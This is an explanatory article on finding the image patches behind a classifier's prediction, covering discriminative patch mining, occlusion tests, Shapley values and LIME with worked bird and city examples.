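# Explaining image classifiers by finding the patches behind a prediction

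## What it means for an image patch to be evidence for a prediction

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as a bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Training on labelled photographs sets those numbers, but nobody can tell from them why a particular photograph got its label. One way to explain a prediction is to show the patches that had most to do with it. A patch is a connected piece of the image, usually a square but sometimes a superpixel (a small region of similar pixels).

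Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bird on a cattail "red-winged blackbird". The bird's red shoulder, its black body and the reeds all carry some information about the species. All About Birds' online field-guide entry, *Red-winged Blackbird*, describes the males as glossy black with scarlet and yellow on the shoulders, and lists cattails among the places where people usually see the species. A birdwatcher would point to the shoulder, but the classifier's output may not have depended on it, and "depended on" can mean several things.

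### From pixels to a label

For each class c on its list, the network computes a number s_c, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The logit and the probability are both class scores, but the same patch can affect them differently. Suppose the logits are 6 for red-winged blackbird, 4 for rusty blackbird and 1 for American crow, which gives probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Suppose also that a patch of black plumage adds 2 to the logits of both blackbirds. The red-winged blackbird's logit rises by a third, from 6 to 8. Its probability rises only from 0.876 to 0.880, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The plumage is therefore strong evidence when measured by the logit but hardly evidence at all when measured by the probability.

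A convolutional network computes its logits by sliding small filters over the image. Each filter multiplies the values beneath it by learned weights and adds up the products, and later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. The result is a feature map, a grid with one vector per location. For example, *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) uses a 14 × 14 grid from ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, with 2,048 numbers at each location.

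Each cell of such a grid only roughly summarizes the part of the photograph beneath it, because pixels outside that part can also influence it. The region of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field. This is 3 pixels wide after one layer of 3 × 3 filters and 5 pixels wide after two, and layers that shrink the grid make it grow much faster. In a network as deep as ResNet-152, it covers the whole photograph, so a vector over the shoulder may also contain information about the cattail.

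Vision transformers, the other common design, cut the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a vector called a token. With patches of that size, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each layer then mixes information between tokens, so the caution about receptive fields applies here too. After the first mixing step, the token that began as the shoulder can hold information from anywhere in the image.

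The mixing works by attention, which is a weighted average. The network computes a number e_i for each location or token i, and a softmax turns these numbers into attention weights:

a_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j), with output Σ_i a_i v_i

Here v_i is the vector at i. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so an even spread over 196 locations gives each about 0.005. Convolutional networks can use attention too, with the weights spread over the locations of a feature map. What a location contributes to the output is the product a_i v_i, and the weight is only one factor in that product. Let single numbers stand in for the vectors: a cattail with weight 0.6 and value 0.1 contributes 0.06, and a shoulder with weight 0.1 and value 3 contributes 0.3. An overlay of the weights would nevertheless show the cattail as six times as bright. (A vision transformer also computes many sets of weights,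 several per layer, so somebody has to decide which of them to display or how to combine them.)

### Seven senses of "evidence"

Methods that explain predictions by patches use different criteria for what makes a patch evidence. The table applies each criterion to the blackbird photograph. "Masking" means replacing part of an image with grey, black, blur or invented content.

| A patch is evidence for the label if it... | For the red shoulder, this means that... | This is a fact about... |
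|---|---|---|
| is typical of the class and rare elsewhere | red shoulders recur in photographs of this species and seldom appear in photographs of others | a data set |
| is necessary | the prediction changes when someone masks the shoulder | one model on one image |
| is sufficient | the prediction stays when someone masks everything else | one model on one image |
| adds to the class score | the shoulder's share of the score for "red-winged blackbird" is positive | one model on one image |
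| matches a training patch | the shoulder's vector lies close to a stored vector (a prototype) tied to a patch from a training photograph | one model on one image; which prototypes are in store is a fact about the model alone |
| favours one class over a named rival | the shoulder speaks for "red-winged blackbird" against, say, "rusty blackbird" | a data set, or one model on one image, depending on the method |
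| receives attention | the shoulder's attention weight is high | one model on one image |

In the first sense, a patch is evidence for a class if it appears often in pictures of that class and rarely in pictures of others. In Doersch, Singh and colleagues' *What Makes Paris Look like Paris?* (2012), cars fail the second test because every city has them, and the Eiffel Tower fails the first because it is in too few of the pictures. Patches that pass both tests are called discriminative patches. Finding them requires labelled photographs and some way of judging which patches look alike, but not a classifier whose predictions need explaining.

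Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Suppose a crude classifier outputs "red-winged blackbird" whenever a photograph contains a red shoulder or a cattail. If a photograph contains both, masking either one leaves the label unchanged, so neither patch is necessary, though each is sufficient by itself. If the classifier instead requires both, each patch is necessary and neither is sufficient. The photograph, the label and the patches a birdwatcher would pick are the same in both cases.

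The "or" rule also makes it hard to treat each patch as adding its own amount to the score. Either the shoulder or the cattail alone produces the full score, and the two together produce no more. Giving each patch a figure therefore requires a rule for dividing the credit, and different rules give different figures. If the network computes a separate score for every patch and adds them up, its own arithmetic determines the division.

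Whether a patch is evidence for a class can depend on which other class it is compared with. Black plumage is good evidence that a bird is a red-winged blackbird rather than a cardinal, but it doesn't help distinguish a red-winged blackbird from a crow. *How Do You Tell a Blackbird from a Crow?* (Berg and Belhumeur, 2013) compares pairs of species using labelled photographs, so its comparisons describe a data set. *SCOUT* (2020) instead derives its regions from a trained network. For example, it picks out the throat and bill to tell a Laysan albatross from a sooty albatross. The two methods could easily pick the same patch for largely unrelated reasons.

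Surveys of the field sort explanations in a similar way. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single image, from semi-local ones, which concern a class or concept, and global ones, which concern the whole model. All three kinds describe a model, including the semi-local kind, which describes a class as the model represents it. The scheme therefore has no category for facts about the photographs alone. This gap is easy to miss because a picture of a red shoulder looks the same whichever procedure selected it.

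### What the model used, and what supports the label

Park and colleagues divide explanation systems into two kinds. Introspective explanations are meant to reflect a network's inner workings and decision process, while justification explanations are meant to show which visual evidence supports a decision, whether or not the network used it. For example, someone asked how they know a bird is a red-winged blackbird will probably mention its shoulder. That is a good justification even if they recognized the bird from the marsh around it.

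In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguished introspective explanations, such as "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", from justifications, such as "because it has red eyes". They focused on justifications because people without detailed knowledge of computer vision may find them more useful. They argued that a good justification must be true of the particular image and must also set the class apart. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" is true of the grebe but fails the second condition because it also describes a Laysan albatross.

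The way Hendricks and colleagues trained their system shows how loosely a justification can be connected to the classifier. The system writes a sentence about a photograph, given image features and a class label. It is trained partly to match descriptions that people wrote of the same photographs. Training also rewards each sentence with p(C | sentence), the probability that a second network assigns to the correct species C when it receives the sentence and no image. The second network named the right species, out of 200, for only 22% of the validation sentences, but they found it good enough to train with. A sentence earns a high reward by mentioning traits that distinguish the species, and the reward does not depend on which pixels influenced the image classifier. The label even helps to select the evidence, since they suggest that knowing the species can correct the system when it would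 otherwise mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow.

In the same way, a patch can be good evidence for a label even if the classifier didn't use it. Training adjusts a network to produce correct labels, regardless of which parts of the image it uses. If most training photographs of red-winged blackbirds include cattails, the network can get the right label from the cattails, the bird's red shoulder, or both. The shoulder is excellent evidence for the label in every case, because that depends on the birds and the photographs, not on the network. A program could find the red shoulder by comparing labelled photographs and print it next to the prediction. That would be a sound justification for the prediction, but the reader would learn nothing about the network from it.

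Red-winged blackbirds also perch on telephone wires. A network that relied on reeds may well misclassify those photographs, and someone shown the shoulder as the justification would have had no warning of this. All About Birds describes the females as streaky brown, a bit like a large, dark sparrow. If the network labels a female correctly, it must have used something other than a scarlet shoulder, so the patch most typical of the males doesn't help explain that prediction.

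The justification here lacks what is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what the model used, whether or not it looks sensible to people. A heat map (an overlay that shows how important each part of the image is) that highlights the cattail may look like a mistake and still be entirely faithful, while a neat box around the shoulder may convince everyone and be unfaithful. Wan and colleagues warn that explanations which a separate procedure produces after training may not reflect the model's true reasoning and are often fragile or misleading. The alternative is to build the explanation into the network, as prototype models do, though Wan and colleagues note that this can reduce accuracy somewhat.

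It would be unfair to fault a justification for not doing something it wasn't meant to do. Park and colleagues accept that justifications would not necessarily help an engineer debug a system. They regard the question "why would one say this is an image of a calico cat" as a basic AI problem in its own right, and they compare their model's output to one person's account of another person's actions.

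Where attention belongs in this scheme is less settled, even within one research group. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, classed attention maps as introspective because a network largely ignores what is at a location it gives almost no weight. But its model computed one attention map while answering a question and another while justifying the answer, and only the first could show how the model decided. For a photograph of a skier, the first map centred on the skis and legs, while the second picked out other evidence. By 2018 the group was presenting the model as a justification system.

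The terminology also varies. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) uses "justification" only for explaining why an image shows a target class rather than one specific distractor. This is the sense with a named rival in the table above.

Park and colleagues' survey of visual explanations lists methods that find "discriminative visual patches" as one family, alongside studies of what single neurons represent and the more common heat maps and attention maps. Their two examples of the patch family are the Paris study, in which Doersch and colleagues wanted to know what gives a city its look, and the bird study, in which Berg and Belhumeur wanted to teach people to tell similar birds apart. Park and colleagues gave examples of introspective explanation from the other two families but did not classify the patches. By their definitions, the patches seem closer to justification,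 since neither study set out to explain a classifier's decisions.

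## Finding patches that separate classes across a set of images

The Paris study and the bird study each produce a list of patches that describes photographs, not a classifier. Judging whether these lists could still explain a classifier requires knowing how each study chose its patches.

### Mining twelve cities

Doersch and colleagues first ran an informal survey in which they showed 11 people who had been to Paris 100 random Google Street View images, half of them from Paris, and asked which ones were Paris. The subjects tried to ignore any text in the images and still got 79% right. They said afterwards that a few local details, such as a balcony or a street sign, were usually enough to tell. Finding these details by computer is hard because a single image contains more than 25,000 candidate patches, and very few of them are distinctive.

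The researchers downloaded Street View panoramas from 12 cities: five in Europe, four in the United States, and São Paulo, Mexico City and Tokyo. They cut two pictures from each panorama, one facing each side of the street, which gave about 10,000 images per city. They avoided the photo-sharing site Flickr because its users favour famous landmarks. The Paris images formed the positive set, and those from the other eleven cities the negative set.

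As the cars and the Eiffel Tower showed, a useful patch has to be both frequent in Paris and distinctive of it. Distinctive patches are easy to find, because almost any patch is unique when examined closely enough. For example, a smear of graffiti on a shutter occurs in only one image, so it doesn't help with the other 9,999 Paris images.

To find such patches, Doersch and colleagues first tried grouping similar ones and keeping the groups that came mostly from Paris, but this worked poorly. The standard grouping method, k-means, assigns each patch to the nearest of k group averages and then recomputes the averages. With small patches, it produced groups of edges and corners. With larger patches, it produced groups whose members didn't look alike, because distances become less meaningful when each patch is a list of thousands of numbers. Methods that used the city labels during grouping did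 no better. The researchers argue that all these methods fail because they divide up the entire collection of patches, nearly all of which are uninteresting, so the few useful patches of balconies end up grouped with many patches of ordinary masonry.

Their own method starts with 25,000 random high-contrast patches from Paris, called seeds, and tries to build a good group from each one, without sorting the whole collection. Each seed is a square at least 80 pixels wide. The program divides it into an 8 × 8 grid and describes each cell with 31 numbers for edge directions, using a standard descriptor called HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), and 2 for colour. This gives 2,112 numbers per seed.

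For each seed, the program finds the 20 most similar patches across all 12 cities and counts how many are from Paris. A seed that shows a car matches cars in every city, while a seed that shows something that doesn't recur has roughly random matches. Since a twelfth of the images are from Paris, either kind of seed would have only one or two Parisian matches out of 20. The check therefore tests for both frequency and distinctiveness. About 1,000 seeds remain after this check and the removal of near-duplicates.

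Many of these still have poor matches, because the similarity measure gives every part of a patch equal importance. One seed contained a street sign and, by chance, a dark vertical bar along its right edge. All of its nearest neighbours had the bar too, although the bar has nothing to do with street signs. To fix this, Doersch and colleagues trained a detector for each seed. The detector is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives a patch x the score

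s(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each of the 2,112 numbers and b is a constant. Training sets the weights so that the seed's five best matches in Paris score high and patches from the other cities score low. If dark bars are just as common in London, training has a reason to lower the weights on the bar.

The next step is to run the detector, take its five best detections in Paris as new examples, and train again. Done naively, this achieves little, because an SVM with 2,112 weights can fit five patches almost perfectly. The same five then rank highest again, whether or not they were good examples.

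### Training on one half, testing on the other

Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012) solved this problem in *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches* by splitting their images into two halves, training the detectors on one half and running them on the other. Each detector's top five detections on the second half became its new training examples, and the halves swapped roles. They repeated this until the top five stopped changing, usually after four or five rounds. An accidental resemblance among five patches in one half is unlikely to recur in the other, so a detector has to find a pattern that repeats. They also dropped any detector that fired fewer than twice on the new half.

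Singh and colleagues had no class labels in their main experiment. They compared a "discovery" set D with a set N of 6,000 random photographs from Flickr, which stood in for the visual world at large. They ranked the detectors partly by the confidence of their best firings and partly by a ratio they called discriminativeness:

discriminativeness = firings on D / firings on D and N together

A detector that fires 40 times on D and 10 times on N scores 40/50 = 0.8. People who looked at the ten best firings of each of the top 30 detectors judged 73% of the firings, on average, to be visually consistent with their group.

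Doersch and colleagues added the city labels to the procedure and used three rounds and three subsets of images, running each round's detectors on a subset they hadn't been trained on. They then ranked the detectors by the share of their top 50 firings that were in Paris, and kept the best few hundred. The rounds helped one seed whose first neighbours were mostly plain windows, with only a few that had railings. Windows with railings differ more from those of other cities, so the detector shifted towards railings from one round to the next. Another seed never improved, and they dropped it because of its low final score. Mining one city took about 1,800 hours of processor time. The later method in *Mid-level Visual Element Discovery as Discriminative Mode Seeking*, by Doersch, Gupta and Efros, needs only one pass through the data.

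### How well the Paris patches held up

The top-ranked patches for Paris show doors, balconies, windows with railings, street signs and lampposts. Doersch and colleagues compared them with a respected book on the city's nineteenth-century architecture and found some of the book's examples among them. They don't give a count, so this is a fairly weak check.

Their test on new images is better. They ran the top 100 Paris detectors on unseen images, half of them from Paris, and looked at each detector's 100 strongest firings. On average, 83% were in Paris, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure for Prague was 92%. But these percentages depend on the mix of images. Suppose a detector has 83 firings in Paris and 17 elsewhere on the balanced set. The original collection had eleven images from elsewhere for every one from Paris, so at the same threshold we would expect 187 firings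 elsewhere for every 83 in Paris. Only 31% of the firings would then be in Paris, still far above the 8% expected from picking images at random.

In another test, 22 people saw 100 patches, half from Paris and half from Prague, and had to say which city each came from. Half the patches were top-ranked and the other half were random high-contrast patches. The subjects got 78.5% of the top-ranked patches right and 58.1% of the random ones. They did about as well with a single top-ranked patch as people in the first survey did with a whole street scene, although the tasks differed, since this one involved only two cities.

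An artist made two ten-minute sketches of the same Paris photograph. She made the second several days later, with the photograph's ten most distinctive patches in front of her. Ten out of 11 people thought the second sketch looked more like Paris. She had already drawn the scene once, which may have helped a little.

Doersch and colleagues also compared the Latin Quarter and Luxembourg area with other parts of Paris rather than with other cities. Closed shutters became one of the area's defining features, and the researchers guessed that this was because many owners live elsewhere.

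### Telling two birds apart

Berg and Belhumeur used 11,788 images of 200 bird species, which is far fewer photographs and many more classes than in the Paris work. But people had labeled as many as 15 parts on each bird, such as the beak, nape and tail, so the program could compare wings with wings. The Paris method compares whatever looks similar.

Berg and Belhumeur had already built the features they needed in *POOF*. "POOF" stands for "part-based one-vs-one feature", and each feature is defined for a pair of species and a pair of parts. For example, one feature uses the wing to separate red-winged blackbirds from rusty blackbirds, with the eye as the second part. The program rotates and scales every training image of the two species so that the wing and eye lie on a horizontal line, 64 pixels apart. It crops the image around them, divides the crop into small cells, and records the colours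 in each cell. A linear SVM then learns to separate the species. The cells with large weights show where the species differ, and the program keeps the connected block of these cells around the wing. It trains a second SVM on this block alone. The feature's value for a given photograph is the output of this second SVM, and its sign shows which species' side of the boundary the photograph falls on.

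Twelve parts remain once the program has mirrored photographs so that nearly all show the left eye, and has dropped the right eye, wing and leg. This gives 12 × 11 ways to choose a part to measure and a different part to align by. Each choice comes in two versions, one for colours and one for edge directions, so there are 264 features for every pair of species. Berg and Belhumeur rank them by the score

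d = (μ₂ − μ₁)² / (σ₁σ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the feature's averages for the two species and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations. For example, if the averages are 1 and −1 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.8, then d = 2² / (0.5 × 0.8) = 4 / 0.4 = 10. The score rises when the species are further apart or when each is more uniform. Doubling every value of a feature leaves d unchanged, so one can compare features whose outputs have different scales.

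The score is a rough guide, though, because it multiplies the two standard deviations. If they were 0.1 and 4 instead, their product would still be 0.4 and d would still be 10. If the values follow bell curves, the best balanced cut-off puts about 6% of each species on the wrong side in the first case and about 31% in the second, because one species varies so much that many of its members look like the other. A birdwatcher who relies on a highly ranked feature can therefore still be wrong fairly often.

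Ranking each feature by itself also produces repetition. In *High-Level, Part-Based Features for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, Berg (2017) ranks features that distinguish great egrets from snowy egrets, two white herons. The top three all appeared to be about beak colour. After he filtered out features that resembled each other, the list also included the way the mouth extends beneath the eye and the long, slender neck.

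To show a feature to a reader, the program picks one photograph of each species. It uses three criteria:

1. The photographs should show the difference clearly. The program aims for values that are somewhat exaggerated for each species but not extreme, since extreme values may come from odd individuals.
2. They should otherwise look alike. If the feature is beak colour and both species can be brown or black, a brown bird next to a black one would send the reader to the wrong difference.
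3. The birds should be in the same pose.

The program scores each pair on the three criteria, which count equally, and chooses the pair with the lowest total. It then draws an ellipse around the cells where the SVM's weights are above a small threshold, to mark the part of the bird that the feature depends on.

Berg and Belhumeur found that many of the features these ellipses highlight also appear in the *Sibley Guide*, a bird guide, including the Canada warbler's black "necklace" and the yellow-breasted chat's white "spectacles". This agreement is the evidence that the ellipses mark the right features. Berg and Belhumeur did not test whether anyone learned to identify birds from the pictures. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), which swaps patches between photographs of two birds, tested this for its own explanations and found that people learned better with them than with example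 photographs alone.

### Mining with newer models

The Paris method becomes expensive as collections grow, because it searches for matches across all the images and trains a separate detector for every seed. Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, replaced both steps with an image generator. They used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures by predicting the random noise that someone has added to a photograph. The model also receives a text, such as one that names the country where the photograph was taken. If the name of the country makes the prediction better in some part of the image, that part is typical of the country. They define typicality as

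T(x | c) = E[L(x, ε, ∅) − L(x, ε, c)]

Here L is the error in predicting the noise ε in image x, c is the text with the country's name, ∅ is the same text without it, and E is the average over many samples and amounts of noise. If the average error over a patch is 0.30 without the name and 0.26 with it, the patch has a typicality of 0.04.

Siglidis and colleagues trained the model further on the collection they wanted to study, such as 344,224 street views from ten countries. They took the five most typical patches from each image, kept the 1,000 best overall, and grouped these with k-means. The groups included American mailboxes, Thai bollards and Japanese electricity warning signs. K-means worked better here than it did for Doersch and colleagues, probably because the patches were already distinctive and had better descriptions, but it still sometimes put different things in the same group.

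They also rewrote the Paris method in a modern programming language and ran it on the same street views. It returned more textures and much more vegetation than it had in 2012. They attribute this difference to the original images, which came from selected cities and are not available outside the project. The appeal of the Paris results therefore came partly from the choice of photographs.

A test on chest X-rays gives a more sobering idea of how precisely typicality can locate something. Experts had drawn boxes around signs of disease in 879 images. After training on X-rays with disease labels, the typical regions overlapped with the boxes better than before, but the score only rose from 3.2% to 9.6%, where 100% would be perfect. (The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which rewards a map for covering the boxes without spilling outside them.)

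Other recent systems describe the differences between image sets in words. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, 2024) tested this on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. *UrbanSense* (2025) applies this approach to cities and filters out generic terms, which extends the older distinctiveness requirement to words. The remaining terms were "city walls" and "clock tower" for old Beijing, and "small villages" and "narrow streets" for old Shenzhen.

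*Visual Chronicles* (Deng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared periods rather than places, using 20 million Street View images from each of two cities, New York and San Francisco, taken between 2011 and 2023. A multimodal language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, first listed what had changed at each location. The system then looked for changes that recurred in at least 500 places, such as new outdoor dining areas. Deng and colleagues also tested whether language models could name such trends from general knowledge alone. Without images, the models gave only broad answers, such as "store closures".

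They also measured how well different tools detect changes, using 200 locations where they had labelled the changes by hand. Comparing HOG descriptors of successive images gave an average precision of 16.44%, against 76.56% for Gemini. This is a different task from finding distinctive patches, so the HOG score doesn't measure the accuracy of the 2012 method, but it does suggest that edge directions capture little of a scene's meaning. Descriptions in words are less precise about location, because a phrase like "narrow streets" doesn't identify a particular patch.

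*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech et al., 2025) compares similar classes by altering a photograph to show what its subject would look like in the other class. For butterflies, the changes that mark the viceroy are a line across the wings and a smaller head with fewer dots. These images serve the same purpose as Berg and Belhumeur's paired photographs, but they can keep the rest of the scene the same, whereas real photographs of two birds always differ in other ways too.

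Berg and Belhumeur also depended on hand-marked parts, and newer work tries to find the parts automatically. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) uses the edges in an image to divide the object into regions, averages the features of DINO (a network trained on images without labels) within each region, and groups the regions into parts. It uses regions because square patches often straddle a boundary. About 22% of the patches on objects mixed more than one part, and those near boundaries were harder to assign. After finding the wings of two species, one still has to compare them to see whether they differ.

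### When an accident looks like evidence

Doersch and colleagues had more trouble with American cities, where their method found only a few distinctive elements, some of them road tunnels and brands of car. They suggested that American cities have less stylistic coherence and that cars dominate their streets. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* on the paper agreed and listed the abundance of cars among its interesting insights.

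The cars and tunnels may instead reflect how the images were collected. The cars in the data are those that happened to be on the street when the Street View vehicle drove past, and a vehicle that takes panoramas at short intervals will photograph the same tunnel many times. A detector whose top 50 firings all come from one tunnel in Boston gets the same perfect score as one that fires on balconies on 50 different buildings in Paris, though the balconies are much better evidence of what the city looks like. Training on separate subsets doesn't solve this if pictures of the same tunnel end up in every subset, and testing on unseen images doesn't solve it if those include the tunnel too.

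Deng and colleagues count places instead of images and require 500 of them, which helps somewhat. But one of the trends they found in San Francisco was miles of overpass painted blue. Although the change is real, it was presumably one decision about one structure, which appears in many places because it is long.

Siglidis and colleagues found a clearer case, in which some of the patches with the highest typicality showed flaws left by the processing of street views, or by the printing and scanning of old portraits. The flaws do separate the labels in the collection, but they aren't features of the country itself. Websites that advise players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street view was taken, even recommend the street-view flaws as shortcuts.

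Discarding such patches is right for someone who wants to know what Brazil looks like, but it may be wrong for someone who wants to know what a classifier uses. A classifier trained on these images could well rely on the flaws, for the same reason that GeoGuessr players do. A list limited to sensible architecture would then leave out what explains the classifier's predictions.

### When a distinctive patch explains a classifier

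Suppose someone trains a network to name the city in the Street View images from 2012. The mined balconies would be a fair first guess at how the network recognizes Paris, but they explain its predictions only if it uses the same cues.

Networks can differ in this respect even on identical images. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) compared how pairs of networks arrange the same photographs internally. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, did a better job of organizing two types of gibbon that look different. In another comparison, only a network with extra training on wildlife photographs kept two species of maple well apart. A list of distinctive patches computed from the photographs would be the same for both networks in each pair, so it can't account for the difference between them. (The comparison concerned internal representations rather than the reasons for particular predictions,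 so it doesn't reveal which cues either network would use.)

A network may also use information that no patch contains. Doersch and colleagues acknowledged that their method finds only local elements and misses larger structures, such as whole facades. *A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026) suggests that the layout of open space could be another cue. It models the space visible to someone moving along a path, and the model is not given the name of the city. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could still tell Manhattan from Paris 89.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the best result from single frames and about 64% for always answering "Manhattan". A network with access to such layouts could recognize Paris without relying on local details such as balconies.

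Patches are much more closely linked to a prediction when the classifier takes them as its input. Singh and colleagues built such a classifier for 67 types of indoor scene. They found 210 patches for each type, such as arches and benches for churches, and trained a linear SVM on the patch detectors' scores. The classifier was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 29.8% for a standard method that used the same kind of edge descriptor. Because the SVM computes its predictions from these scores, its weights show how much each patch counts.

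The top-ranked feature for red-winged and rusty blackbirds was probably not an input to Berg and Belhumeur's bird classifier. The classifier scores each species with a weighted sum of 5,000 part-based features, which they chose at random from over five million, so the feature had only about one chance in a thousand of being included. The classifier named the right species for 73.3% of test images when it received the hand-marked parts. It may well have used wing colour through features built for other species, but checking this would require its weights, which d doesn't include.

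This matters in practice because the two kinds of output can appear in the same product. Birdsnap, a field guide that Berg and his colleagues released as a website and an iPhone app, names the birds in photographs that users upload and shows the marks that distinguish similar species. A user could easily take those marks as the reason for the identification.

Typicality comes closer to explaining a model only when that model is the diffusion model itself. A diffusion model can classify an image by trying each label and choosing the one that gives the smallest error. The error without a label is the same for every candidate label, so the typicality map for a label shows which parts of the image raised or lowered that label's score. For any other classifier, the map is only a guess at which parts affected the score.

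For an ordinary network, one has to remove the balcony from the image, run the network again, and see whether its output changes. A global explanation can combine many such runs, for instance by collecting the minimal sufficient sets of patches that keep the prediction "Paris" across many images.

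## Testing patches by hiding or revealing them

To test whether a balcony in a photograph affects a classifier's score for "Paris", a program usually paints over the balcony with plain grey or black. If the score falls, something about those pixels mattered in that photograph. The program needs only the network's outputs, so it can test any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, distinguish what a network has learned to do from how its internal mechanisms do it. Masking mostly helps explain what the network has learned. The results can depend heavily on which patches the program hides together and what it paints over them.

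### Sliding a square over the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They had trained it on 1.3 million images from 1,000 classes. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. The drop at position u is

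Δ(u) = f_c(x) − f_c(x with a grey square at u)

where f_c(x) is the score for class c on image x. A heat map of these drops is brightest where a patch comes closest to being necessary.

One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it.

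Researchers still use this procedure. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, explain a bee's label through concepts that experts have named, such as a green head and thorax, or pollen on the hind legs. For each concept they train a predictor h, which scores how likely the concept is to be present. To show a novice what the concept looks like, their program divides the photograph into an N × N grid, blackens one patch at a time, and highlights the patch

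(a*, b*) = argmin h(x with patch (a, b) black)

Removing this patch gives the concept its lowest score. The formula always returns a patch, even if none makes much difference. If a bee carries pollen on both hind legs, blackening one leg may barely change the score, and the lowest score could then come from blackening an irrelevant patch. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights are sensitive to patch size and don't prove that the concept is present. They did not measure how accurately the highlights locate it. The highlights also describe the concept predictor, which the researchers trained separately from the classifier that names the bee, so they are closer to a justification than to an account of how the classifier reached its label.

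### When either of two patches is enough

Single-patch occlusion works badly when evidence is redundant, as with the bee's two legs. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a bird the following class scores, none of which depend on the sky.

| Visible parts of the bird | Class score, with or without the sky |
|---|---|
| beak and wing | 0.95 |
| beak only | 0.90 |
| wing only | 0.90 |
| neither | 0.05 |

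Hiding the beak lowers the score by 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and so does hiding the wing. Hiding the sky doesn't change it. On a heat map, the beak and wing would look only slightly more important than the sky, and adding up the drops would give the whole bird a total of 0.10. Yet hiding the beak and wing together lowers the score by 0.90, nearly the entire score.

The small drops show that neither the beak nor the wing is necessary on its own, not that the classifier barely used them. A larger square covering both would reveal that the classifier relies on them, but it would also cover whatever lies between them. Testing pairs of patches is possible, though an image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and the evidence may be spread over three or more patches.

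Shapley values, which come from game theory, take every combination into account. Imagine starting with all the parts hidden and revealing them one at a time. If the beak comes before the wing, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.85. If it comes after the wing, it raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95 and contributes only 0.05. The beak comes first in three of the six possible orders of beak, wing and sky, so its average contribution is

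(3 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.05) / 6 = 0.45

The wing also gets 0.45 and the sky gets 0. Together these make 0.90, which is exactly the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with everything hidden. For n patches, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when only the patches in S are visible, and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out patch i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before i.

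Shapley values fix the underestimate, but they don't show how the two parts combine to produce the score. The table below compares the classifier above with two others that match its scores when both parts are visible and when both are hidden.

| How the classifier combines beak and wing | Score with one of them | Loss from hiding one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| either is enough | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
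| each adds its own share | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| it needs both | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

All three classifiers have the same Shapley values, although the first would still recognize the bird if its beak were hidden and the third would not. The loss column is better for predicting what happens when a branch covers the beak, so both the loss and the Shapley value are worth reporting. The number of scores needed to compute exact Shapley values also grows quickly, from 8 for three patches to 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, for 50.

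### Hiding many patches at random

The usual way around this cost is to try a random selection of masks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME first divides the image into superpixels. It then creates many altered copies, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out, and records the classifier's score for each copy. A list z′ describes each copy, with a 1 for every superpixel that is still visible and a 0 for every grey one. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ to the scores by minimizing

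Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the classifier's score for the altered copy z. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) makes copies count for less as their distance D from the original image grows, and σ controls how fast this happens. LIME limits how many superpixels can have a weight in w other than zero (Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten in their image example), and the explanation shows those with positive weights.

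The choice of σ matters when evidence is redundant. Suppose LIME uses all eight masks of beak, wing and sky, counts them equally, and adds a constant term to g. The best fit gives 0.45 to the beak, 0.45 to the wing and 0 to the sky, the same as the Shapley values. Now suppose σ is smaller, so that each hidden part cuts a copy's weight to a tenth. Copies with neither beak nor wing then hardly count, and the weights for beak and wing fall to about 0.12. As σ shrinks further, they approach 0.05, the value from single-patch occlusion. Depending on σ, LIME can therefore make the beak appear important or nearly irrelevant for the same classifier.

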